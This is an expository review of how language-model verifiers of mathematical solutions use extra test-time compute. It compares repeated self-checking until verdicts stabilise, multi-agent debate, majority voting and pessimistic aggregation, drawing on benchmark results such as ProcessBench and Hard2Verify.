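# Parallel Sampling and Repeated Self-Critique in Verification by Language Models

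## What a verifier does and two ways to give it more computing power

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it is given. It can write a solution to a mathematical problem, or it can assess a finished solution. A language model that assesses solutions is called a verifier. Its verdict on a solution is accept, reject, or the number of the first wrong step. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) write the simplest case as a function V(x, y) that takes a problem x and a solution y and returns either PASS or REJECT.

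Many problems need no verifier. If the answer is a number, a short program can compare it with the known one, and most mathematical benchmarks work this way. A proof can't be checked like this because it has no final answer to compare. Even where a short answer exists, a correct one is weak evidence of correct reasoning, because guessing the answer is often much easier than deriving it, as Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics read solutions in which open models had reached the right final answer. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and in 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, both sets of olympiad-level problems.

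Proof-checking software such as Lean can determine mechanically whether a proof is correct, but someone must first translate the proof into its formal language. Nie and colleagues say this still takes a lot of effort for research mathematics. Without such a translation, human experts or language models must check the proof, and the experts have little time. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls verification the demanding step now that models write papers faster than people can referee them. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, about half had no verification. Weak verifiers also let false lemmas accumulate in automated provers, which use accepted lemmas in later proofs. Liu concludes that developers should give more computing power to the verifier as well as the prover.

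### Judging a whole solution and finding its first error

Experiments give verifiers one of two tasks. In whole-solution judging, the verifier accepts or rejects the solution. In first-error identification, the solution is divided into steps numbered from 0 to n − 1, and the verifier gives the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. Zheng and colleagues ask for the earliest error because it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. If one step finds x = 2 when the right value is 3, the algebra after it may follow every rule but still rely on the wrong value.

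Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) noted in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. But a verifier that rejects a wrong solution for a bad reason gets full credit for the whole-solution verdict and none for the first-error verdict. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived both kinds of verdict from GPT-5's step-by-step labels. GPT-5 scored 89.5 out of 100 on whole solutions and 75.7 on first errors, using the balanced F1 measure explained below.

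Benchmarks also define errors differently. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake or lacks sufficient justification. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking advanced proofs, separates the first fatal error, which makes the proof invalid, from recoverable errors, which are local defects that need not invalidate it. A verifier that flags minor flaws could therefore look accurate under the stricter definition but seem to report too many errors under the more lenient one.

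### Scoring a verifier

Two rates describe a verifier's behaviour. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions it rejects; in first-error identification, the verifier must also identify the step with the first error. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts is a false acceptance. Some papers report the false negative rate, the share of correct solutions the verifier rejects, which equals 1 − TPR.

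Plain accuracy can hide a useless verifier. Suppose a test holds 80 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 80%, although it has checked nothing. Its TPR is 1 and its TNR is 0. Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, exposes this:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) = 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0) = 0.

A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6 would score 0.72. Rejecting everything fails in the same way. The Hard2Verify benchmark has 163 wrong solutions and 37 correct ones, so blanket rejection is 81.5% accurate and again has a balanced F1 of zero. (Several papers call this measure just "F1", which elsewhere usually means a different formula, with precision in place of TNR.)

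Balanced F1 can fall close to zero. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on Omni-MATH, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B judged 98.3% of correct solutions correctly but only 0.9% of wrong ones, for a balanced F1 of 1.8 out of 100. Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern among weak verifiers generally. As overall performance falls, TNR drops towards 0 and TPR rises towards 1. Since a coin flip scores 50 on whole-solution judging, a method can produce a large gain in a weak, lenient verifier's balanced F1 just by making it harsher, without making it better at finding errors.

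Balanced F1 treats the two kinds of mistake alike, but in practice one may do much more harm than the other. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the false negative rate, say at 5%, and seek the highest TNR within that limit. They reason that correct solutions to hard problems are rare and must not be lost, while every false acceptance wastes an expert's time. If 100 of 1,000 candidate solutions are correct, a verifier with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 70% passes 95 correct solutions and 270 wrong ones, so experts read nearly four solutions for each correct one. At a TNR of 90%, they read about two.

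### Independent verdicts, longer reasoning and repeated rounds

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A verifier can use more test-time compute in three ways.

Parallel sampling draws several independent verdicts on the same solution and combines them. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so identical prompts can lead to different verdicts. Majority voting returns the most common verdict, while pessimistic aggregation rejects the solution if any verdict reports an error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, uses majority voting and accepts a final proof if at least two of three separate GPT-5.5 runs vote PASS. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), the success of parallel methods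 depends on coverage, meaning the chance that at least one sample is right, and on how well the combining rule picks out that sample. With only two possible verdicts, coverage is easy to achieve because whenever samples disagree, one of them must be right, so most of the difficulty lies in the combining rule.

A verifier can also generate more reasoning before it gives a single verdict. Current models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and many have a reasoning effort setting that controls its length.

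Sequential self-checking instead calls the verifier again after it has answered. The first prompt contains the problem and the solution. Each later prompt also contains the verifier's previous verdict and reasoning, with an instruction to judge again. In *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a version that repeats this until the verdict is stable. They describe parallel sampling as horizontal scaling and their own method as vertical scaling.

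The literature uses the word "sequential" for both longer reasoning and repeated rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, a method is sequential if each new state builds on the one before it, which covers both adding a step to a chain of thought and refining a finished draft. Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, apply the term to splitting a problem into sub-questions. Pandit and colleagues use it for longer reasoning when they report that sequential scaling substantially improves step-level verification and that parallel scaling does not. They ran GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and never gave a verifier its own verdict to review, so their result doesn't show that repeated rounds help.

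Within one pass, a model can suspect an error in step 4 and drop the suspicion before committing to a verdict. A second round instead starts from a finished verdict and the argument for it, and uses a different prompt. It also requires another call, in which the model has to process the whole solution again. But each round leaves a visible verdict, so a program can detect when the verdicts stop changing.

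Higher reasoning effort can be used with either parallel sampling or sequential self-checking, so the dispute is between those two methods. They can also be combined. Guo and colleagues run several verifiers in parallel, each with access only to its own history, and take a majority vote after every round.

### Revising a verdict and revising a solution

Repeated self-critique can change either the verdict on a solution or the solution itself. In Guo and colleagues' procedure, the problem and solution stay fixed from round to round, and the model can change only its verdict and supporting reasoning. In iterative refinement, which Venktesh V and colleagues list among the common uses of test-time compute, the model rewrites the solution. Much of the research on "self-correction" concerns this rewriting, which matters less here.

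Liu describes a case of the latter kind. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two bases studied in representation theory coincide, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify, the verification system of Nie and colleagues, then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro had fixed this error, ChatGPT and Codex went over the new version three more times without objecting to anything, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. Because the proof changed between OSVerify's two reviews, this case doesn't show whether a verifier reaches a better verdict by checking an unchanged proof again.

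Experiments on rewriting therefore give indirect evidence about verification. If accuracy falls after a rewrite, the model may have judged a correct solution to be wrong, or it may have found a real error but corrected it badly. A rise in accuracy may come from the critique or just from having a second attempt.

Another difference is that a self-correcting model reviews its own work, whereas verification benchmarks mostly contain solutions by other models. Pandit and colleagues checked whether this matters and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, missed a larger share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of two rival models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so the errors in them may just have been harder to see, rather than Gemini having a blind spot for its own mistakes.

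### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from five collections of labelled solutions. ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, is a first-error benchmark of 3,400 cases, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and three experts had to agree on each label. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, mainly because the experts disagreed, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the hardest cases.

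For PRM800K, an older dataset, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A single model generated all the solutions, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Guo and colleagues use 300 problems from PRM800K and count neutral steps as correct.

In *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) built MathCheck from 129 GSM8K problems. Its 516 text items for locating an error are all wrong solutions, which a language model produced by inserting mistakes into correct ones. To include solutions that a verifier should accept, Guo and colleagues add correct GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench and call the mixture MathCheck*. Because the wrong and correct solutions come from different sources, a verifier might distinguish them by style as well as by mathematics.

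Hard2Verify is closer to current use. It has 200 responses by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and human experts labelled all 1,860 steps. Open-ended questions account for 78.5% of the responses. The benchmark is also much harder than ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has a balanced F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on the same first-error task here. However, only 37 responses are fully correct, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the whole-solution TPR by almost three percentage points.

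IMO-GradingBench, by Luong and colleagues, contains 1,000 solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with human grades from 0 to 7. The verifier must classify each solution as correct, almost, partial or incorrect, without a reference solution. The four classes are roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best model in their 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

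Researchers disagree about how best to use extra computing power to reach a verdict. Guo and colleagues propose that the verifier re-examine its verdict until it stops changing. Others prefer to collect many independent verdicts and combine them with a good rule, and sceptics of self-critique expect further rounds to add little or to turn right verdicts into wrong ones. Nie and colleagues propose giving the second stage a different task, checking one alleged error at a time. Much of the disagreement is about whether repeated rounds still bring gains under a matched budget, in which each method may use the same number of calls, tokens or dollars, and whether a verdict that has stopped changing is more likely to be right.

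## The case for self-checking until the verdict is stable

Guo and colleagues make the most developed case for repeated rounds of self-checking. They released their method, Temporal Consistency, in March 2025 and published it that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. At the time, one common way to get a better checker was to train a process reward model, which learns from labelled steps to score each step of a solution. Guo and colleagues object that this training needs many expensive labels, that the resulting models do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and that the underlying model limits how well they perform. Temporal Consistency uses an existing model without further training.

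### The procedure

The input is a problem P and a solution S, divided into numbered steps. K verifiers work side by side. In the experiments they are copies of one model, so they differ only through random sampling. In round 1, verifier i receives the problem, the solution and an ordinary checking prompt, and returns a verdict (loc) with the reasoning behind it (res):

(loc(i, 1), res(i, 1)) = LLM_i(P, S, X_verify)

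In every later round t, the verifier receives a different prompt, together with its own verdict and reasoning from the round before:

(loc(i, t), res(i, t)) = LLM_i(P, S, X_self-check, loc(i, t − 1), res(i, t − 1))

No verifier sees what the others wrote. After each round, a program finds the most common verdict, maj(t), and the share of verifiers that gave it, p(t). These results only determine when to stop and what to return, and the verifiers don't see them.

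The procedure stops once two conditions have held over the last q rounds, where q is the consistency requirement:

- the majority verdict has stayed the same: maj(t − q + 1) = … = maj(t)
- its support has not shrunk: p(t − q + 1) ≤ … ≤ p(t)

If this never happens, the procedure returns the majority verdict of the final round, T.

Suppose there are five verifiers and q = 3. If three of them choose step 2 in the first round, then four in each of the next two, the procedure stops after round 3. If support for step 2 instead falls from five to four and stays there in round 3, the procedure continues, even though step 2 had at least as much support in every round as in the first case. It then needs a fourth round with at least four votes for step 2. The rule sets no minimum level of support, so two votes out of five in each of three consecutive rounds are enough if the other three verifiers disagree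 among themselves.

Guo and colleagues describe this rule as a heuristic. Most verifiers reach a stable verdict within a few rounds, so the procedure can finish easy cases early and spend more computation on cases where the verdicts keep changing. The second condition reflects their intuition that support for a correct verdict should grow, or at least hold steady, as the verifiers repeat their checks.

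### The second-round prompt

In the first round, the model follows a prompt from Zheng and colleagues, who created ProcessBench, to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the index of the earliest error. Guo and colleagues wrote their own prompt for self-checking, in which the model is a secondary verifier that has to check the work of a "first verifier", although the first verifier was the same model one round earlier.

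The prompt warns that the first verifier may be wrong and that the model "cannot just accept their result". The model must check each paragraph as if solving the problem from scratch, and must not hesitate to disagree. If it finds any error, "no matter how minor", it must return the earliest paragraph that contains one. It may answer −1 only if the whole solution is correct.

A model might find it easier to reject a verdict that appears to be someone else's, though Guo and colleagues didn't compare this framing with one that presents the verdict as the model's own. The model is told to work from scratch, but the required output format has it assess each paragraph in light of the first verifier's reasoning, so a second-round verdict is not an independent sample. The second prompt also adds a demand to report even minor errors, so verdicts could become harsher in round 2 regardless of what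 the model learns from its earlier reasoning.

### A worked example

Guo and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a word problem. Julia has run out of plastic spoons and buys a package. Her husband gives her 5 more. She uses 3 while cooking and has 12 left when she sets the table. If her package held x spoons, then x + 5 − 3 = 12, so x = 10.

The solution under review gives 5 as the answer. Step 0 restates the story correctly. The first error is in step 1, which adds 5 + 5 to get 10 new spoons. This assumes that Julia's package held 5 spoons, but the size of the package is the unknown.

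Three verifiers judge the solution and return steps 1, 0 and 0. One of the two that chose step 0 marks it wrong for giving the total as 10, which it doesn't do. The other marks it wrong for having Julia start with no spoons, although the problem says she had run out. A majority vote at this point would return 0, the wrong answer.

In round 2, each verifier rereads the solution alongside its own earlier critique. The second verifier changes its verdict from step 0 to step 1 after finding that step 0 doesn't calculate anything yet. The third also switches to step 1, where the calculation goes wrong. All three verdicts are now 1, and they stay that way in round 3. With q = 3, the procedure would still need a fourth round because the majority verdict in round 1 was 0.

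The two mistaken verifiers changed their verdicts without seeing the response of the one that was right. The method's main attraction is that a verdict that starts in the minority can win without any verifier arguing for it. But the complaints about step 0 were easy to refute by rereading the step. A verifier that has misunderstood a theorem may well repeat the misunderstanding when it rereads the proof.

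### Why a second look might beat a vote

Majority voting works poorly when errors are hard to spot. Suppose each verifier has a 30% chance of catching a subtle error and otherwise accepts the solution. The chance that at least three out of five catch it is only 16%, so voting does worse than a single verifier. Guo and colleagues say they looked beyond voting because the correct verdict is often in the minority. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also found majority voting nearly useless for checking proofs, but it recommends a different rule for combining verdicts rather than further rounds of checking.

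Self-checking can help here only if the individual verdicts improve. Let a be the chance that a wrong verdict becomes right in a given round, and b the chance that a right one becomes wrong. If a share r of the verdicts is right now, the expected share after the next round is

r′ = r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a

This is larger than r as long as r is below a / (a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a share of 40% rises to 54% after one round and 62% after two, and it levels off at 75%. If the two chances are the other way round, the share falls from 40% towards 25%. (Real rates needn't stay constant from round to round, but the direction depends on the same comparison.)

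Guo and colleagues expect models to be more consistent and confident when they review a correct verdict than when they review a wrong one. This is plausible because a correct verdict has a valid argument behind it, which the model can reconstruct, while a wrong verdict often rests on a misreading that the model may not repeat.

The reasoning fails for the model's systematic mistakes, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge their method could reinforce. Evidence from outside verification benchmarks is also mixed. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), answers left unrevised after a challenge were more accurate for two of three model pairs on GPQA's science questions, but not reliably so on a harder set.

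### Debate as the rival method

Debate also uses several rounds, but the models receive each other's answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that Guo and colleagues use as a baseline. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning and updates its own answer. This step can be repeated.

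Du and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for two rounds, which raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single answer to 81.8%. Majority voting reached 69.0%, and a single model that reflected on its own answer reached 72.1%. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0%, compared with 81.0% for voting and 75.0% for reflection. These experiments tested question answering, so they bear only indirectly on verification, but they made debate a natural method to try. Du and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other fairly readily. Prompts that made the models slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

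Guo and colleagues think this agreeableness is especially harmful in verification. A verifier that wrongly reports an error tends to write a long argument that sounds logical, while one that correctly finds no error writes little. A model that reads both may accept the longer argument.

In their example, a solution correctly computes Amy's score on a history test as 8 + 18 + 15 = 41 points. Two of three verifiers accept it. The third reports an error in step 3 because the step multiplies 5 × 0.60 × 5 instead of 5 × 5 × 0.60, while acknowledging that the result is the same. Given this critique, one of the two accepting verifiers calls the order misleading and also reports an error in step 3, which makes the majority verdict wrong.

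Isolation would have prevented that change but wouldn't have removed the original complaint. An instruction to report any error "no matter how minor" might even encourage such complaints.

Later experiments on question answering support the concern about persuasion. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared debate with a vote on the models' initial answers, using ten groups of three models on three tasks. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases. One mixed group's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Debate hurt all ten groups on common-sense questions but helped six of them on grade-school mathematics.

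In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B models' average accuracy on formal logic questions fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds of debate, but it hardly changed on most other tasks. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which a model kept its answer when it reflected alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. Of these changes, 30% corrected a wrong answer, 34% replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

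But isolation isn't the only remedy. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models debate whether a response contained a mistake. When the models had to reach a consensus, the stronger one often abandoned a correct judgement, and the pair performed at about the average of its two members.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions so that each model supplied evidence the other had missed, backed it with quotations that a program checked for exact matches, and left the decision to a judge. This version beat the earlier forms of debate and, under the same token budget, single models that used repeated sampling and voting. The models made different errors, so a perfect way of combining two of them would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. Isolated copies of a single model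 can't draw on these differences, however many times each copy checks itself.

### Results for six models

Guo and colleagues tested their method on ProcessBench, MathCheck* and PRM800K. Voting, debate and self-checking each used five verifiers. Debate ran for two rounds, and self-checking used q = 3 with at most ten rounds. The single-pass baseline used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Voting takes five calls, debate ten and self-checking at least fifteen, so the methods had different budgets despite using the same number of verifiers.

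Four of the models were general-purpose chat models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, and Mistral 7B. The other two were small models that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger model R1, a process called distillation. The number before the "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

The table shows balanced F1 for every method on ProcessBench. For the other two benchmarks, it shows the best of the three baseline scores, followed by the self-checking score.

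| Model | Single pass | Voting | Debate | Self-checking | MathCheck*: best baseline / self-checking | PRM800K: best baseline / self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 80.4 / 84.8 | 38.0 / 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 | 90.8 / 91.8 | 50.7 / 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 35.5 | 13.3 / 60.2 | 6.8 / 22.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 22.5 | 26.4 / 37.4 | 13.0 / 13.3 |
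| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 | 89.3 / 89.5 | 55.1 / 57.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 56.7 / 82.5 | 46.7 / 50.2 |

Self-checking came first in all 18 comparisons. That consistency is the strongest evidence in its favour, because a method that made no difference would be unlikely to win every time across six models and three benchmarks. The size of the gain varied widely between models. On ProcessBench, self-checking beat voting by 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 30.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The mean gain was 11.2 points, but the median was only 5.7, because the two Llama-based models raised the mean.

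Some of the smaller margins could easily be noise, because Guo and colleagues ran each experiment once. On PRM800K, self-checking led the best baseline by 0.3 points for Mistral, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for GPT-4o mini. With only 300 problems, changing a few verdicts could reverse any of these leads.

The largest gain, by Llama 3.1 8B, is hard to interpret for another reason. The model's balanced F1 on ProcessBench started at about 5, so low that becoming harsher could by itself raise it a lot, and the second prompt strongly encourages the model to find errors. The results tables report only balanced F1, not the two rates it combines, so readers can't tell whether the model got better at judging the mathematics or only became harsher.

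R1-Distill-Llama-8B's results are similarly puzzling. On the grade-school problems of MathCheck*, it scored 35.9 in a single pass and 82.5 with self-checking. The model could evidently judge most of these solutions, so something about the first prompt or the first attempt must have kept it from doing so.

The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B support the method better. The model was already a reasonable verifier, scoring 54.8 in a single pass and 64.8 with voting on ProcessBench, the largest of the three benchmarks. Self-checking raised that score to 71.3. On MathCheck*, however, self-checking added only 0.2 points to the 89.3 reached with voting. Self-checking also raised the ProcessBench score of a larger distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, by 10.6 points over a single pass. Guo and colleagues say this brings it level with DeepSeek-R1.

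The same results only partly support the criticism of debate. Debate scored higher than voting in 11 of the 18 comparisons and lower in six, with one tie. Persuasive wrong arguments may have lowered debate's accuracy somewhat, but reading other verifiers' reasoning helped at least as often as it hurt. For GPT-4o on PRM800K, debate raised the score from 42.6 with voting to 50.7, and self-checking added less than a point to that.

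### Easy and hard problems

Guo and colleagues also split ProcessBench by difficulty when evaluating R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The easy half comes from GSM8K and MATH, and the hard half from the two olympiad-level sources.

| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Voting | 44.3 | 53.5 |
| Debate | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Self-checking | 70.2 | 64.2 |

Self-checking had a smaller lead on hard problems than on easy ones, contrary to their conclusion that it has a particular advantage on harder problems. Its lead over voting fell from 25.9 points on the easy problems to 10.7 on the hard half, its lead over debate fell from 13.9 to 5.4, and its lead over a single pass was slightly smaller.

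This would make sense if a second look mainly corrects careless misreadings like those in the spoons example. In a hard proof, the verifier may lack the knowledge to recognise the error on any reading. But voting and debate both scored higher on the hard problems than on the easy ones, which is strange, so it would be unwise to conclude much from one model's results.

### The comparison with GPT-4o

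The paper's most striking claim is that self-checking lets models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperform GPT-4o on ProcessBench. The two distilled models scored 71.3 and 67.2, compared with 62.5 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's score comes from a single pass, while each small model used five verifiers and at least three rounds.

GPT-4o reached 69.1 with the same procedure. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still scored 2.2 points higher, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored lower. In their discussion, Guo and colleagues cite the 69.1 and say that both small models surpass it, which is true only of the Qwen model.

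A lead of 2.2 points is still impressive for such a small model, but much of it is probably due to distillation. Unlike GPT-4o, the distilled models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. With voting alone, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was already within about a point of GPT-4o.

### Newer models and later tests

These models are now old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and DeepSeek released the distilled models in January 2025. In December 2025, *OPV*, which introduced a trained verifier for long solutions, described ProcessBench as saturated, with most long-reasoning models scoring above 90 at detecting whether a solution contains an error. That is easier than finding the first error, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones above, but they suggest that extra rounds would now gain little on ProcessBench. Its solutions came from models that didn't reason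 at length, and the mistakes in them tend to be elementary.

Newer models may also need the method less. A model that reasons at length often rechecks its work before giving a verdict, which was part of the second round's purpose. But newer models write solutions with subtler errors, and a verifier could gain more from checking those a second time. There seems to be no direct replication of Temporal Consistency on current models that would settle the question.

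The closest later test concerns answering questions, so it is indirect evidence. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical models for three rounds. In one condition the models debated, and in another each model revised its answer alone, seeing only its own previous answer, much as in Guo and colleagues' procedure. Both conditions ended with a vote. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on difficult subjects from MMLU and on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school math problems with large, awkward ones.

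Isolated revision scored higher than debate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, although both gaps for Llama 3.1 8B were small enough that they could be due to chance. The widest gap was for Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, where isolated revision scored 48.3% and debate scored 20.7%. Debate also used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because every model read the reasoning of nine others.

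A third condition replaced the other models' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM-Hard was 63.2% with this irrelevant text, compared with 58.8% for real debate and 61.0% for isolated revision. So any gain that model made from a second attempt didn't come from the other models' arguments.

These results support keeping the verifiers apart, but they are weaker evidence on whether extra rounds are better than extra samples. Bertalanič and Fortuna's single-pass baseline was one model, and with Qwen it scored 25.6% on GSM-Hard. The rise to 61.0% therefore combines the effects of revision and a vote among ten. They report that team accuracy under isolated revision tended to rise from round to round, so revision probably contributed something. But they limited each GSM-Hard answer to 350 tokens, and a model that ran out of space in the first round could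 have improved in the second just by having room to finish.

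## The case for many independent verdicts

Guo and colleagues responded to the weakness of majority voting by adding rounds of self-checking. Other researchers keep the verdicts independent and change the rule that combines them. If a verifier finds a subtle error in three of ten passes, the combining rule only has to keep the other seven from outvoting those three. Independent passes can also run at the same time, whereas rounds of self-checking must run one after another.

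### Majority voting and pessimistic aggregation

Suppose that in one pass, a verifier finds the error in a wrong solution with probability t and reports a non-existent error in a correct solution with probability f, its false-alarm rate. A single pass then has a TNR of t and a TPR of 1 − f. Now suppose the verifier judges the same solution n times, where n is odd and the verdicts are independent.

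A majority vote rejects a wrong solution only if more than half of the passes find the error:

TNR = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k passes out of n. As n grows, the share of passes that find the error approaches t. The majority therefore becomes almost certain to reject the solution if t is above one half, and almost certain to accept it if t is below one half. In the second case, extra votes make the verifier worse at catching errors.

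Under pessimistic aggregation, a wrong solution gets through only if all n passes miss the error, and a correct one only if no pass raises a false alarm:

TNR = 1 − (1 − t)^n

TPR = (1 − f)^n

With t = 0.3, f = 0.02 and nine passes, the two rules give very different results:

| Rule | TNR | TPR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30% | 98% | 0.46 |
| Majority of nine | 10% | almost 100% | 0.18 |
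| Pessimistic, nine passes | 96% | 83% | 0.89 |

Pessimistic aggregation does so well here because false alarms are 15 times rarer than detections. If the false-alarm rate f were 0.1 instead, nine passes would accept only 39% of correct solutions. Balanced F1 would peak at about 0.70 with four passes and fall with more.

The rule can also reduce the number of calls, since a program can stop at the first reported error. In the example, a wrong solution would then need 3.2 passes on average instead of nine, though a correct one would still need 8.3. To stop early, the program must run the passes one after another, so it loses the speed of running them in parallel.

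### When the verdicts aren't independent

These formulas assume that all wrong solutions are equally hard to catch, so that a miss on one pass makes a miss on the next no more likely. In practice, some errors are obvious to a given model and others are very hard for it to detect. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, represents this by giving each solution its own chance of acceptance. Repeated verdicts on the same solution are independent given that chance, but they are correlated overall because the chance varies from one solution to another.

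The same idea applies when the rejection chance q varies from solution to solution and averages t among the wrong ones. The TNR of pessimistic aggregation is then the average of 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is at most 1 − (1 − t)^n because (1 − q)^n is a convex function of q. By the same argument, the TPR is at least (1 − f)^n. So correlation makes pessimistic aggregation catch fewer errors than the formula gives, but also reject fewer correct solutions.

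In the extreme case, a verifier always catches 30% of wrong solutions and never catches the rest, so its TNR is 30% under any rule and with any number of passes. In a milder case, half of the wrong solutions have a 55% chance of rejection on each pass and the other half have a 5% chance, for the same 30% average. With nine passes, pessimistic aggregation then catches 68% of wrong solutions instead of 96%, and majority voting catches 31% instead of 10%.

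With very many passes, majority voting rejects any solution that a single pass is more likely than not to reject. Pessimistic aggregation rejects any solution that a single pass has some chance of rejecting, including a correct one that the verifier misjudges once in a hundred passes. So more verdicts do not guarantee a correct result under either rule.

### Three kinds of pessimistic verification

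In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, a team based at Tsinghua University argues that real verifiers are close to the favourable case. Finding an error is hard, so any single pass is likely to miss it. But current models usually give sound reasons when they do report an error, so false alarms should be rare. The team tested three versions of the rule:

- Simple: the verifier reads the whole proof n times.
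- Vertical: a program cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines, and the verifier checks each chunk once. It still receives the problem and the full proof as context.
- Progressive: the verifier first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. As soon as a check finds an error, the program rejects the proof and spends nothing more on it.

With three levels, the progressive version makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. Obvious errors take only one call to catch, while proofs that pass the early checks get a closer reading. In all three versions, the prompt instructs the model to ignore minor, easily fixed flaws and reject only for a critical error, which should also reduce false alarms.

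The team first compared the simple version with majority voting on 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench. The pessimistic score rose steadily with more passes, while the majority score barely moved. If all errors were equally hard, the majority's TNR should have clearly risen or fallen. The flat result is more consistent with a mix of easier and harder errors, where extra votes tip some wrong solutions towards rejection and others towards acceptance.

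On the full set of 1,000 solutions, the three-level progressive version raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 0.768 to 0.833. Its TPR fell from 0.917 to 0.850, and its TNR rose from about 0.66 to 0.816. The test counted only solutions with full marks as correct, so a verifier that followed the prompt and overlooked a one-point flaw would lose credit.

The team also measured the cost per solution:

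| Model | One pass | Simple, 12 passes | Progressive, 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.78 ($0.006) | 0.87 ($0.071) | 0.85 ($0.014) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.52 ($0.001) | 0.77 ($0.018) | 0.79 ($0.005) |

The progressive version gets most or all of the gain with between a fifth and a third of the compute of twelve full readings. The team also found it more efficient than a longer chain of thought. So the choice of what to check seems to matter about as much as the number of checks.

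These scores also give a rough test of independence. GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the correct solutions among the 300 in a single pass. If its false alarms were independent, twelve passes would accept only 38% of them, and balanced F1 couldn't exceed 0.55. The measured score was 0.87, so the false alarms must fall repeatedly on the same few solutions.

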